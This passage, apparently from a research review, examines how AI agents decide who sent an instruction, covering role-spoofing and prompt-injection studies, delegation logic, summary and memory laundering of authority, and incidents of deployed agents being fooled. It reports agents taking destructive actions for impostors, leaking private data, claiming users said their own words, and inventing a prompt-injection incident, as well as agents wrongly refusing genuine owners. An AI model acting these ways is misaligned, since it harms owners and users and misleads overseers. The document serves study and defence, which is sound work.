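Later work supports part of Ye and colleagues' conclusion. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) adapted the role probes to two newer open models, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B, and measured how strongly injected text registered as system text. They scored the results by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless text, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On Qwen, the AUROC was 0.82 for successful attacks and 0.63 for failed ones. On Gemma, the gap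 was much smaller, with 0.80 for successful attacks and 0.76 for failed ones. Gupta and Tembey describe their version as exploratory, and it measured a different role from the one in Ye and colleagues' hijacking experiment.

A measure of how far the model's attention had shifted away from the trusted instruction identified successful attacks better, scoring 0.95 on Qwen and 0.89 on Gemma. Confusion about roles is therefore probably only part of why attacks work. Gupta and Tembey also cite a study of Qwen3-8B by Dong and colleagues, who examined 634 turns in which a probe had correctly flagged an injection. In 47% of them, the model explicitly recognised the risk but did nothing to protect itself.

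*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) also points to a separate step between reading instructions and choosing one. When system and user instructions conflicted, Llama-3.1-8B usually followed the user, but its hidden states could be used to predict which instruction it would follow. Adjusting those states raised its compliance with the system instruction from 13% to 53%. Ye and colleagues' hijacking experiment had no such direct intervention, but this one covered only one model and four kinds of conflict. The signal that predicts which instruction the model will follow also may not represent who gave it.

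The evidence shows that models often misjudge who is speaking and that some attacks succeed because of this, but it does not show that every successful attack works this way.

### Newer models use different cues

In principle, a model can reliably tell who is speaking just by finding the most recent of the scaffold's special tokens, which outside text can't contain, and reading the role beside it. According to Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, a transformer (the standard design for language models) could do this with only two layers.

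They think models fail to learn the method because ordinary training does not require it. In normal conversations, user messages sound like users, tool results look like data, and the markers match both. A model can identify roles almost perfectly from any of these cues, and which one it uses matters only when somebody makes them conflict.

Edelman and colleagues tested which cues models use by asking them whether a snippet came from a tool. In some conversations, the content suggested the wrong role. In others, the content was random web text and the only misleading cue was a set of imitation markers written in ordinary characters. Gemini 3.6 Flash was hardly ever fooled by content but failed on imitation markers, while GPT-5.4 was fooled more often by misleading content than by imitation markers. So the dominance of style that Ye and colleagues found in four models does not hold for every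 model, but an outsider can forge either cue.

Training Qwen3.5-27B to resist one kind of deception did little to protect it against the other. At first, misleading content and imitation markers both fooled it completely. After training against misleading content, it handled new examples of that kind very well, but its accuracy against imitation markers reached at most 36%. Training against imitation markers gave no protection against misleading content.

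The researchers could see why in a small model they trained from scratch. Before the extra training, the model attended to nearby content to identify the speaker. Afterwards, it attended to markers but did not distinguish real ones from imitations.

Asking the model who sent something is not a dependable check either. When asked, two open models at first named the wrong source for a passage exactly when it had fooled them. Edelman and colleagues then added an instruction to the injected text, telling the model how to answer that question. The text still fooled both models, but Gemma 4 31B now almost always named the correct source when asked, and Qwen3.5-27B did so about three quarters of the time.

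### What do better scores show?

Developers report progress against prompt injection. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports the lowest attack success rate yet on an external benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. But results can vary a great deal between settings. According to figures VentureBeat reported from the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, an attack failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. The rates for repeated attempts matter because someone who can email the payments company's agent can usually try more than once.

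A low success rate can have several explanations. The model may ignore a command because it registers that the command came from a tool, it may recognise a familiar attack, or it may refuse the task no matter who asks. Edelman and colleagues tested for the last explanation by giving models the same questionable office tasks both as real requests from the user and in tool results that imitated the user.

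| Model | Followed the real user | Followed the imitation | Second rate as a share of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.8% | 47.8% | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.8% | 22.0% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 28.6% | 29.7% | 104% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.5% | 43.2% | 66% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.6% | 61.7% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.9% | 45.2% | 96% |

Claude Opus 5 followed 29.7% of the imitations, compared with 43.2% for Claude Sonnet 5, because it more often declined these tasks from anyone. It treated the imitation and the real user almost identically, while Sonnet 5 distinguished more between them. Opus 5 would still score better on a benchmark that counted only successful attacks.

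The test deliberately favored the attacker by letting them put any characters into the tool result. Some real tools filter such text, which would lower the rates without improving the model's judgment. Edelman and colleagues did not run these tasks on Mythos 5, so its benchmark result could partly reflect a better ability to tell where text came from.

The experiments with controls suggest that most of the improvement comes from something other than checking where a command came from. Most of the models that Ye and colleagues tested ignored ordinary commands in web pages, but obeyed the same commands when forged reasoning accompanied them. A model that ignored the commands because they came from a tool should have kept ignoring them, since they still came from a tool. Ye and colleagues conclude that current models resist injections mainly by recognising attacks they encountered in training.

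Edelman and colleagues expect that training on examples of the kind of spoofing they studied may eliminate it, but they add that this would not guarantee that a model had learned a robust way to tell who is speaking.

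## What can an agent conclude from a message passed on by others?

Companies often divide work among several agents, so the payments agent may learn of an approval from another agent. Suppose the company also runs a purchasing agent, which orders goods and writes to suppliers. The purchasing agent sends the payments agent a signed message: "Dana approved invoice 4471 for £1,000." The signature verifies, and the payments agent has good reason to believe the key belongs to the purchasing agent.

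Let X again be the statement "finance approves payment of £1,000 on invoice 4471". The signature shows that the purchasing agent said that Dana said X, but not that Dana said X. BAN's jurisdiction rule can take the payments agent from Dana's statement to X, but the payments agent first needs the premise that Dana did say what the purchasing agent reports her as saying. This premise can be false even if everyone at the company is honest, because the purchasing agent may have read the stranger's email and believed it. An agent that signs a lie with its own key "signs its own lie" (Ghosh, 2026, *PCM*), so the signature doesn't help if the purchasing agent is lying either.

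The payments agent doesn't need the premise if the purchasing agent forwards Dana's own signed message. Lampson, Abadi and colleagues (1992), in *Authentication in Distributed Systems*, point out that when someone forwards a message with a public-key signature, the next reader has the same assurance about its source as the forwarder. A code made with a shared key doesn't work this way, because the payments agent would need the key to check it. The purchasing agent must also forward the message unchanged, because Dana's signature doesn't cover a version of the approval restated in the agent's own words.

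### "Says" and "speaks for"

Lampson and colleagues, two of whom also developed BAN logic, wanted to work out who is responsible for a request that has come through several machines. Unlike BAN logic, their theory doesn't cover secrecy or timeliness, but it treats chains of principals in more detail.

| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A says s | We can proceed as though A has uttered s |
| (A and B) says s | A says s, and B says s |
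| (A quoting B) says s | A says that B says s |
| A ⇒ B | A speaks for B, so if A says something, we can believe that B says it too |

A quoting B does not show that B said anything, since A could be mistaken or lying. An agent can treat A's statements as B's if A "speaks for" B. Formally, this means that A is the same principal as "A and B", so whatever A says, B says too.

Channels, such as network connections and signing keys, are principals too, and only a channel can make a statement to a computer directly. So Dana "says" something to the payments agent only when a channel that speaks for her says it.

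The theory's hand-off axiom lets principals create these relations. If A says that B speaks for A, then B speaks for A. Lampson and colleagues justify it by noting that B could get the same effect by asking A to make each statement, as long as A is competent and available. The hand-off rule, which follows from the axiom, also lets a representative of A do this:

```
A′ ⇒ A        A′ says (B ⇒ A)
-----------------------------
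            B ⇒ A
```

### A derivation through two links

In this notation, the payments agent lacks the premise "the purchasing agent quoting Dana speaks for Dana". Dana can supply this premise through a signed certificate. In the derivation below, Kd is Dana's public key and Kr is the purchasing agent's. Kca belongs to the company's certification authority, a service that certifies who owns which key.

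| Line | Formula | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Kca ⇒ Dana | Assumption |
| 2 | Kca says (Kd ⇒ Dana) | Certificate from the authority |
| 3 | Kd ⇒ Dana | Inferred from 1 and 2 by hand-off |
| 4 | Kd says ((Kr quoting Dana) ⇒ Dana) | Certificate from Dana |
| 5 | (Kr quoting Dana) ⇒ Dana | Inferred from 3 and 4 by hand-off |
| 6 | Kr says (Dana says X) | The purchasing agent's message arrives |
| 7 | (Kr quoting Dana) says X | Inferred from 6 by the definition of quoting |
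| 8 | Dana says X | Inferred from 5 and 7, since the first principal speaks for the second |

Without Dana's certificate, the payments agent can reach line 7 but not line 8.

Line 1 is a strong trust anchor because it lets the authority make any statement in Dana's name. Lampson and colleagues accept this because an authority trusted to identify Dana's key could always vouch that one of its own keys was hers.

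Line 8 can also hold even if Dana has never heard of invoice 4471. The payments agent can treat X as her statement because she agreed to answer for what the purchasing agent attributes to her. Lampson and colleagues limit how long such an agreement lasts by giving each certificate a lifetime, and a conclusion expires when the first of its premises does.

### One delegation that is too broad

Dana's certificate in line 4 doesn't limit what the purchasing agent may attribute to her. Suppose a supplier, whose key is Ks, tricks the purchasing agent into sending one more message:

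1. Kr says (Dana says (Ks ⇒ Dana)).
2. So (Kr quoting Dana) says (Ks ⇒ Dana), by the definition of quoting.
3. So Ks ⇒ Dana, by hand-off, because Kr quoting Dana speaks for Dana.

The supplier can now approve its own invoices in Dana's name, even though every step follows the rules and no key has been stolen. Lampson and colleagues warn in a footnote that the general hand-off axiom is too powerful, for example when A is a group. If each member of finance speaks for finance, any one of them could let an outsider speak for finance.

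They mention a weaker relation that covers only certain statements. Dana could let the purchasing agent speak for her only about approvals under £500. "Ks speaks for Dana" is not an approval, so the supplier's trick would fail. They also define a compound principal, "B for A", which identifies the intermediary. Both parties have to agree to create it. The payments agent could then accept small approvals from "the purchasing agent for Dana" and require large ones to come from Dana herself.

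Recent work on agents builds in limits of this kind. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, treat a delegation as a contract with conditions, such as an expiry time or a required location, that the system checks at each request. They also require each agent to have its own identity instead of impersonating its user. *DelegateGuard* (2026) gives a formal rule for passing authority on. The new grant must keep or narrow the original purpose, add no new kind of data, operation or destination, and allow fewer further delegations. An agent with permission to summarise a confidential contract could therefore let a second agent format the summary for the user, but not let it send the text to an outside address.

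*Delegation Without Trust* (2026) also requires each step to narrow authority, and assumes that an attacker may fully control any agent's model. These rules limit the effects of a false report but don't prevent one. A purchasing agent authorised to relay approvals under £500 can still relay a £400 approval that Dana never gave.

### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its own authority on their behalf. The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the operating system allowed it to write to any file there. Users could name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it.

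Hardy argues that the problem arose because the compiler had authority from two sources, the user and its own licence, and could not indicate which one it was using. Tymshare added a system call for choosing between the two, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable references that both identify a file and authorise their holder to use it. The user would have had to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user with no right to the billing file would not have had one for that file.

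The payments agent is in the compiler's position. It can move the company's money, while the purchasing agent and its suppliers cannot. If it pays whatever the purchasing agent reports as approved, then anyone who can influence the purchasing agent can use the payments agent's authority. Authenticating the sender doesn't prevent this, because the payments agent is already right about who wrote to it. It errs by using its authority without checking whether anyone entitled to approve the payment has done so. Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, gave the first formal definition of freedom from confused deputy attacks, and related it to the integrity of information flows, which concerns what untrusted inputs can influence.

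Agents could also become confused deputies without an attacker. In the test in *EAIR* (2026), an employee asks an assistant an innocent planning question. The assistant can read only a public directory, so it asks a specialist agent that can read full personnel, financial or security records. The specialist may include private details in its answer. The test varies, among other things, whether the request includes the employee's identity and permissions.

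### Several reports from one source

Suppose the purchasing agent, a mail assistant and a record-keeping agent all tell the payments agent that Dana approved the invoice. If all three read the same email, the payments agent has only one piece of evidence.

*LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) tests how twelve models handle the sources of claims they read on web pages. In the benchmark, a report is testimony if its source established the fact directly, and hearsay if it passed through someone who did not. A model "launders" a poorly sourced or circular claim when it presents it as established fact. The tests separate three decisions: working out a claim's lineage, deciding how strongly the model can assert the claim given that lineage, and preserving that decision when another model takes over.

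Models read about a witness who told a second person a fact, who told a third, and so on for up to six steps. They then had to classify how each person knew the fact. Four models made no mistakes, and Gemini 2.5 Flash made one. Five others classified some hearsay as testimony. An explicit list of who told whom helped two of those five. GPT-4o had been right at every depth when reading sentences, but with the list its accuracy fell to 25% by the sixth step.

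**Deciding what to assert.** Jiao and colleagues wrote 100 sets of five pages about invented facts. In each set, all five pages ultimately depended on one weak source, such as an anonymous forum post whose author admits to guessing. Seven models laundered 29% to 96% of the claims, and the other five laundered at most 5%. Those five also accepted 79% to 100% of the matching claims that had independent primary sources, so they were not simply refusing to commit. When one page carried an editor's note that the figure was unverified, no model laundered more than 4%.

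A stricter test used neutral wording throughout and changed only which pages cited which. GPT-5.5 presented a claim as established in 4 of 100 cases when the pages had one origin, and in 93 when they had two. The figures were 12 and 71 for o3, and 0 and 50 for Claude Opus 4.8. No other model's rate rose by more than 11 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 had almost never presented single-origin claims as established in the main test, but did so in 53 and 68 cases in this one. In the main test, they had evidently been reacting to how unreliable the original source sounded, not to every page's reliance on it.

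**Preserving the decision**

Four OpenAI models summarized the pages, then answered from the summary without seeing the pages again. The table shows how many of the 100 weakly sourced claims each model laundered, depending on what it received.

| Model | Recognised the weak sourcing when asked | Laundered, with its own summary | Laundered, with its own summary and its own label | Laundered, with a summary and label from Claude Opus |
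|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 23 | 96 | 73 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 55 | 76 | 44 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 97 | 76 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 92 | 78 | 8 | 0 |

GPT-4o could recognise nearly all the weak claims, but its summaries did not pass that judgment on to the next step. Adding a short label that recorded the judgment solved most of the problem. The label worked equally well as a structured field or a fixed English sentence, so the benefit came from passing the judgment on unchanged.

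The answering models followed wrong labels too. A weaker model had mislabelled 41 of the claims as independently supported, and the answering models presented those claims as established in 159 of 164 answers. Labels therefore help only if whoever assigns them gets them right. All four answering models are from older generations, so newer models may lose less in their summaries. Each hand-off involved only one invented claim, so longer reports may lose more.

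### What summaries leave out

In a summary, "the purchasing agent says that Dana says that invoice 4471 is approved" easily becomes "Dana says that invoice 4471 is approved", and then "invoice 4471 is approved". Each step drops a "says". In the calculus of Lampson and colleagues, only the hand-off axiom allows dropping a "says", and it applies only to statements about who speaks for whom.

The content of a message can survive many retellings. *Faithful, Not Corrective* (2026) found that when a strong model relayed the messages, at least 97.3% of the information tested by questions remained after six steps. But a claim can arrive word for word without its source. *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026) reprints the instruction that OpenAI's Codex software gives a model for summarising a long session. The instruction asks for progress, decisions, constraints,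 preferences and next steps, but not for who supplied each item.

Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, measured how often agents' long-term memories give a claim more authority than its source had. They wrote 350 pairs of conversations, with the same claim in both versions. In one version the user stated it, and in the other it came from a source that could not authorise the later action, such as a third-party report. They tested 49 combinations of model and memory-writing method, and 48 of them produced at least one memory with this error. On average, the memories overstated the authority of 17.8% of the claims from unauthorised sources, recorded 8.2% with their proper standing, and omitted the rest. About two-thirds of the claims they kept from these sources therefore had too much authority.

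When these memories contained only the claim, agents took the action in 50.3% of cases where nobody had authorised it and 49.4% where the user had. Naming the source in the memory's text reduced the rate of unauthorised actions only to 40.5%. A separate label stating the claim's authority reduced it to 5.8%, and the label and named source together reduced it to 2.7%, while agents still took slightly over half of the authorised actions.

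Repeated rewriting makes the problem worse. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol, 2026) gives the example of a buyer who may order lunches and coffee from a caterer until an amendment limits the permission to lunches. An accounting record, which has no power to change permissions, then lists the caterer under "lunches and reception refreshments", and the agent's memory records that wording as a permission. Agents carried out 0.8% of unauthorised requests when models wrote structured memories from the full history at once, and 27.7% when models updated the memory step by step without seeing the earlier history.

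*When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (Chu, 2026) found far fewer errors in the summaries that two small models wrote for themselves partway through a task. Readers confirmed that 0.1% of one model's summaries and 1.3% of the other's claimed an approval that did not exist, but the true rates may be higher because they checked only summaries that a program had flagged. Cerruti and colleagues deliberately included stale statements and misleading advice in their histories, which probably explains much of the difference. Even rare errors can affect what an agent does. In one of Chu's cases, someone approved a change and then withdrew the approval, but the summary still presented the approval as valid, subject to a condition. The agent made the change in two of four runs with that summary, and in none when neutral text replaced the false sentence.

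Summaries also lose conditions. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that in one test suite, summarising preserved on average only 17% of the constraints users had set. "Dana approved the invoice if the goods have arrived" may become "Dana approved the invoice".

Even an accurate list of current permissions may not show which of them should remain after someone's authority is withdrawn. Suppose Dana authorised the purchasing agent to relay approvals, and the company then withdraws Dana's own authority. Whether the purchasing agent keeps its permission depends on whether somebody else had also authorised it. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) proves that two histories can produce identical permissions today but require opposite decisions after the same withdrawal, so a system has to store enough about who granted what to distinguish such histories.

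Four models were also tested on 16 pairs of such histories, and a pair counted as correct only if the model decided both cases correctly. With short extracts from the record, the models got at most two pairs right. When a trusted program also supplied the correct decision for each case, they got 15 or 16 right.

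## What has happened when deployed agents judged identity for themselves?

In the invoice example, an impostor only needs to write a convincing email. In several documented cases, people persuaded deployed agents to accept a false identity or a false claim of authority with about as little effort. Most of these cases were tests on live systems, and one was a crime. The people who reported them could see what the agents wrote and did but not what happened inside the models, so statements about what an agent "inferred" are usually interpretations of its behaviour.

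### A stranger called Chris

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, gave six agents email accounts, lasting memory, control of a computer and access to the chat service Discord. Twenty researchers spent two weeks looking for ways to break them. Each agent had an owner, who had set it up and could change its permissions. One agent, Ash, belonged to a researcher named Chris and ran on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

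Someone other than Chris repeatedly asked Ash for sensitive information about other users. Ash refused and said that such requests should go to Chris. That person then changed their Discord display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. Changing a display name doesn't change the user ID, and Ash noticed that the ID wasn't Chris's and refused again.

The impostor then opened a new private channel under the same false name, where Ash had no access to the earlier conversation or its own suspicions. Ash inferred from the display name and the tone of the messages that it was talking to its owner, wrongly assuming that only Chris would write under the name "Chris". On the impostor's instructions, it began preparing to shut down its system, deleted the files that held its memory and settings, and reassigned administrative access.

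Ash's first refusal was probably less impressive than it looks. Ash could tell from the user ID that "Chris" was the person it had just turned away, without knowing the real Chris's ID. In the new channel, Ash had no earlier message to compare the ID with.

It is unclear how much the false name mattered, because the agents carried out most harmless-looking requests from people who were not their owners. One agent gave a stranger a list of 124 emails. Ash had refused the impostor under their own name, so the false name probably helped. But the new channel also lacked the history that had made Ash suspicious, and nobody tested the same requests there under the impostor's own name.

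In a later test, a researcher posing as Chris told Ash that a man with an invented name was threatening to harm Chris and all Jews, and asked Ash to warn as many people as possible. Ash emailed everyone on its mailing list. The recipients were right to believe that Ash sent the warning, but they couldn't infer from this that Chris had asked for it or that it was true.

### Forged board papers

Anthropic and the startup Andon Labs have run small office shops with an agent called Claudius, built on Claude models. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a staff vote to name a second agent, which was to be Claudius's chief executive. One employee, Mihir, had suggested "Big Dawg". Another told Claudius that their entire part of the organisation had voted for it, and Claudius believed this without evidence. The second employee then proposed changing the name to "Big Mihir". Claudius announced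 that Mihir himself had been elected chief executive, and the people running the project had to take the position back.

Claudius seems to have known which colleagues it was talking to, but it was wrong about whether one of them could speak for a whole department, and then about what the vote had decided.

Anthropic lent the Wall Street Journal a shop run by an agent called Claudius. According to Joanna Stern's account, republished by To Vima, the newspaper's director of data journalism told the first version of Claudius that it was breaking a company rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat, and demanded that it stop charging for goods. The rule was fake, but Claudius set every price to zero.

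The second version ran on a newer model and answered to the chief executive agent, Seymour Cash. For a while it rejected requests for lower prices. Then the reporter Katherine Long showed it a PDF stating that the shop was a public-benefit corporation whose mission included fun. She added minutes of a board meeting that had never taken place. The minutes listed people in the newsroom's chat channel as directors and stated that the board had suspended all for-profit sales and Seymour's power to approve decisions.

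Claudius accepted the papers and told Seymour, which eventually accepted them too, and everything became free again. This decision rested on the false premise that only a real board could have produced such papers. Anyone in the channel could have made them and filled in the directors' names. Seymour's agreement added little assurance that the papers were real, because Seymour ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and, as Anthropic observes, shared many of its blind spots.

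The forged papers probably made some difference, since the second version of Claudius had been refusing price cuts before they arrived, but they may not have been the whole cause. Long had earlier persuaded the first version, over more than 140 messages and without forged documents, that it was a Soviet vending machine. Anthropic suspects that many of Claudius's mistakes came from its training to be helpful. Anthropic and Andon Labs also suggested that the growing history of conversations had made it lose track of its goals. The model also had fewer guardrails than the version customers use.

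A genuine document can also mislead an agent if somebody changes it later. In another case that Shapira and colleagues describe, a researcher who did not own Ash persuaded it to help write a "constitution" for its Discord server. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory, but the researcher could still edit the file and later added "holidays" with special rules and a list of banned members. When reminded to check the constitution, Ash tried to get other agents to shut down. It also removed people from the server when asked to enforce the bans. Ash had the right document but wrongly assumed that the rules had not changed since it agreed to them.

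### Account recovery at Instagram

In 2026, attackers took over Instagram accounts through an AI assistant that Meta had built to help people who were locked out. Krebs on Security (2026) describes a video in which an attacker uses a connection that appears to come from near the victim's home town, requests a password reset and opens a chat with the assistant. The attacker asks the assistant to link a new email address to the account, and it sends a one-time code to that address. According to The Next Web's *Hackers hijacked Instagram accounts by asking Meta’s own AI chatbot*, the attacker then gives the assistant the code, and it displays a button for resetting the password.

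The code works like a nonce. Returning it shows that the person in the chat can read mail sent to the new address, but nothing connects that address to the account's owner. The false premise was that anyone who could read that mail was entitled to the account.

Sources disagree about which part of the system was at fault. The Next Web blames the chatbot for treating the person it was talking to as the owner. Devitt (2026), in *Meta Discloses Instagram Data Breach As Cyberthieves Access up to 20,225 Accounts*, quotes a letter from Meta's lawyer maintaining that the tool "worked properly". According to the lawyer, a bug in separate code kept the system from comparing the new address with the one on file. If the lawyer is right, the agent as a whole still gave strangers access, but the case is poor evidence of how a language model judges identity, because the model may never have been responsible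 for that decision.

The attackers reported that the method failed on accounts with multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity. Meta discovered the fault on 31 May, according to its *Incident Notification* (2026) to Nebraska's attorney general. Attackers had been exploiting it since April.

### Agents that lost track of their own words

In January 2026, the programmer Gareth Dwyer asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to preview an article and list its five worst errors. Dwyer (2026) recounts in *The worst bug I’ve seen so far in Claude Code* that the agent found five bad typos and then wrote, "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is. Please deploy." It mistook its own message for an instruction from Dwyer and published the draft with the typos in it. When Dwyer asked what had happened, it insisted that he had written the message.

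*Claude mixes up who said what* (Dwyer, 2026) cites similar experiences from other users. In one, Claude asked whether to commit some work, meaning record the changes permanently, and then treated its own question as the user's approval. In another, it told itself to tear down a server and attributed the order to the user.

Dwyer first blamed the scaffold, which he thought was labelling the model's internal messages as the user's. In that case, the model would have correctly read a wrong tag. But readers reported the same mistake with other models and interfaces, including ChatGPT, and a fault in Claude Code's scaffold could not explain those cases. The mistake also seems to happen more in very long conversations. The model may therefore be losing track of the speaker, as models do in laboratory tests, but users' screenshots are not enough to show whether the model or the scaffold is at fault.

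The agent Flux in *Agents of Chaos* made the opposite mistake. It saw its own earlier posts on Discord, correctly tagged with its user ID, and concluded that a second copy of itself had written them. It then posted its source code publicly to compare itself with the supposed copy. The confusion lasted about six minutes. Flux was right that the posts came from its account, but it wrongly assumed that it would recognise anything it had written. The side condition on BAN logic's message-meaning rule guards against this mistake.

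### Why suspicion is not enough

An agent can also make the opposite error and reject a genuine instruction as a forgery. Clear accounts of an agent rejecting its real owner are hard to find, perhaps because an ignored owner usually repeats the request. In the nearest case in *Agents of Chaos*, the agent's rejection happened to be correct.

A researcher emailed the agents Doug and Mira from his own address, claiming to be their owner, Andy. He wrote that an impostor had taken over Andy's email and Discord accounts, and asked the agents to stop listening to the "fake Andy". Both agents refused. To check, they messaged Andy's Discord account, received the reply "I am still me, your creator," and took this as proof that the account's user was Andy.

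An impostor in control of the account would have given the same answer. The agents also discussed the email with each other and became more confident, though both relied on the same Discord account. The researcher then offered a photograph and answers to personal questions. Doug replied, "You're offering authentication methods you control." Shapira and colleagues consider this reasoning sound but point out that an owner who really had lost his accounts would have no way to regain the agents' trust.

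The agents were simply less suspicious of the party they already trusted. If they had been more willing to doubt that party, the researcher's email could have turned them against the real Andy. A warning that the owner is an impostor is also a claim about identity, and the agent has to decide whether to believe it.

Suspicion does not always protect the owner either. When another researcher asked Doug to arrange a meeting with Andy, Doug became suspicious and refused, but revealed Andy's private email address in the process.

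Agents sometimes report a suspicious message that doesn't exist. _When Your AI Pair Programmer Starts Making Sh*t Up_, a first-hand account by therealjhuber, describes a coding session in which Claude reported a prompt injection attempt and asked how to proceed. The user told it to investigate, then asked whether the attack was real. Claude searched the files, found nothing and admitted that it had invented the incident.

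When most messages are genuine, an agent's wrong refusals can outnumber its correct ones. Suppose the payments company receives 10,000 emails in Dana's name, 100 of them forged, and its agent refuses 90% of the forgeries but also 5% of the emails Dana wrote. It would stop 90 forgeries and 495 genuine emails, so about 85% of its refusals would be wrong. Staff would soon get used to overriding refusals, including the correct ones.

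### Comparing the cues

The cases differ in what the agent relied on and in who could supply it.

| Case | Main cue | Who could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Ash and the false Chris | Display name and tone | Any Discord user who could message Ash |
| Claudius and the board | Document format and familiar names | Anyone in the chat channel |
| Ash and the constitution | A document at a saved link | Anyone who could edit the file |
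| Instagram | A code sent to a new address | Anyone with an email account |
| Claude Code | Apparent place in the conversation | The agent itself |
| Flux and its twin | User ID | Flux |

The user ID was the only cue that was hard for an outsider to copy, and it helped Ash in the first channel. Flux had the same kind of cue and still drew the wrong conclusion, so a reliable cue is not enough.

An official format does not always persuade an agent either. In one test, a researcher sent an agent fake configuration commands and tags claiming administrator status. The agent rejected more than 14 variations and described the tags as "words in angle brackets". But many of these messages asked for something obviously harmful, such as instructions for starting a car without its key, while Long's papers asked only for free snacks. The agent may have refused because the request was harmful, not because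 it doubted the sender's authority.

We can't tell from these cases which cue is the most dangerous or how often agents make such mistakes. Shapira and colleagues were looking for weaknesses, not estimating failure rates. Several researchers failed to impersonate an owner before one succeeded, and the team did not record every failed attempt. The staff and reporters who tested Claudius were also trying to fool it. Dwyer suspects that people notice an agent talking to itself mainly when it gives itself permission to do something harmful.

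The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* list 20,225 people affected in the Instagram case. Calculating the assistant's error rate would also require the number of recovery requests it handled, from both attackers and genuine owners.

Two agents running on the same model can respond differently to the same request. Doug and Mira both ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and belonged to Andy. When a researcher separately asked each to move a file, Doug refused and Mira did it.

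## Which beliefs about a message's origin can an agent justifiably hold?

When the impostor opened a new channel as "Chris", Ash could justifiably believe that somebody with that display name had written to it. Ash acted on the much stronger belief that its owner wanted it to shut down. Several other beliefs fall between these two in strength, and each needs its own evidence.

Shearer (2011), in *Assumptions, trust, and names in computer security protocols*, treats a protocol as an argument from what a participant has to assume to what the protocol is meant to make them believe. Shearer observes that, all else being equal, a protocol that requires more trust is riskier. The table applies this idea to messages like the one about invoice 4471, starting with the weakest belief. The trust anchors are the assumptions the agent still has to make once it has the evidence.

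| Belief | Evidence needed | Trust anchor | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| This text is in my transcript | The text itself | The model reads its transcript correctly | The model has invented or misremembered the text |
| It came through this channel | The scaffold's tag or log | The scaffold labels text correctly and outsiders can't imitate its labels | A summary that dropped the source, or a tag that also covers other text |
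| The holder of this key signed it at some time | A signature that verifies | Nobody can forge a signature without the key, and the verifying program works | A flaw in the signature scheme, or a "verified" notice that the sender typed |
| They did so recently and for me | A signature covering the agent's name and a nonce it has just issued | The nonce was new and unpredictable | A repeated nonce, or a different recipient's name |
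| The key belongs to Dana | A certificate, or a record that she registered the key in person | Whoever checked her identity did it properly, and only she has the private key | A false registration or a stolen key |
| Dana wrote it | A signing step in which she approves the exact words | Her device shows her what it signs, and nobody else uses it | Malicious software, or an assistant working from her account |
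| Dana meant it and had authority | Wording with only one reasonable reading, and a current record of her powers | The company keeps that record up to date | A remark mistaken for an order, a £500 limit, or a move to marketing |

If the agent has only the cleartext email, it can justifiably hold only the first two beliefs, because the email shows only that somebody put those words in the accounts inbox. Even the weakest belief can be false, as when Claude reported an injection attempt that was not in the files.

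If a thief signs with Dana's key, it is still true that a holder of the key signed, but no longer true that only Dana holds it. An agent doesn't have to learn these things in the table's order, since the company can establish whose key it is months before any message arrives. To act on Dana's authority, though, the agent needs every link between the message and Dana, and a strong link doesn't make up for a weak one. If thieves sign one message in 10,000 but colleagues at Dana's unlocked computer send one in 100, an agent that attributes every message to Dana will be wrong roughly 1% of the time.

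### Lowe's grades of authentication

Lowe's *A Hierarchy of Authentication Specification* (1997) defines four grades of what one party may conclude about another at the end of a protocol. *Extending the Authentication Hierarchy with One-Way Agreement*, by Wilson, Asplund and Johansson, expresses these grades using two events. Commit(A, B, n) means that A finishes a run, apparently with B, using the data n. Running(B, A, n) means that B took part in a run, apparently with A, using n. Every grade requires each Commit to have a matching Running, but the grades differ in how closely the two must match.

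| Grade | If Commit(A, B, n) happens, what else must be true? | With the payments agent as A and Dana's mail program as B |
|---|---|---|
| Aliveness | Running(B, anyone, any data) | Dana's program has signed something for somebody |
| Weak agreement | Running(B, A, any data) | It has signed something for this agent |
| Non-injective agreement | Running(B, A, n) | It has signed this approval for this agent |
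| Injective agreement | Running(B, A, n), and no other Commit uses n | It has signed this approval for this agent, which accepts it only once |

The difference between the last two rows could cost the company £1,000. Under non-injective agreement, the agent might receive Dana's approval twice and pay twice, correctly believing each time that she had approved the payment.

In Lowe's own attack, B had the guarantee in the first row but not the one in the second. B finished a run that appeared to be with A, and A had been running the protocol, so A was alive in Lowe's sense. But A had been running it with the intruder, so B did not have even weak agreement.

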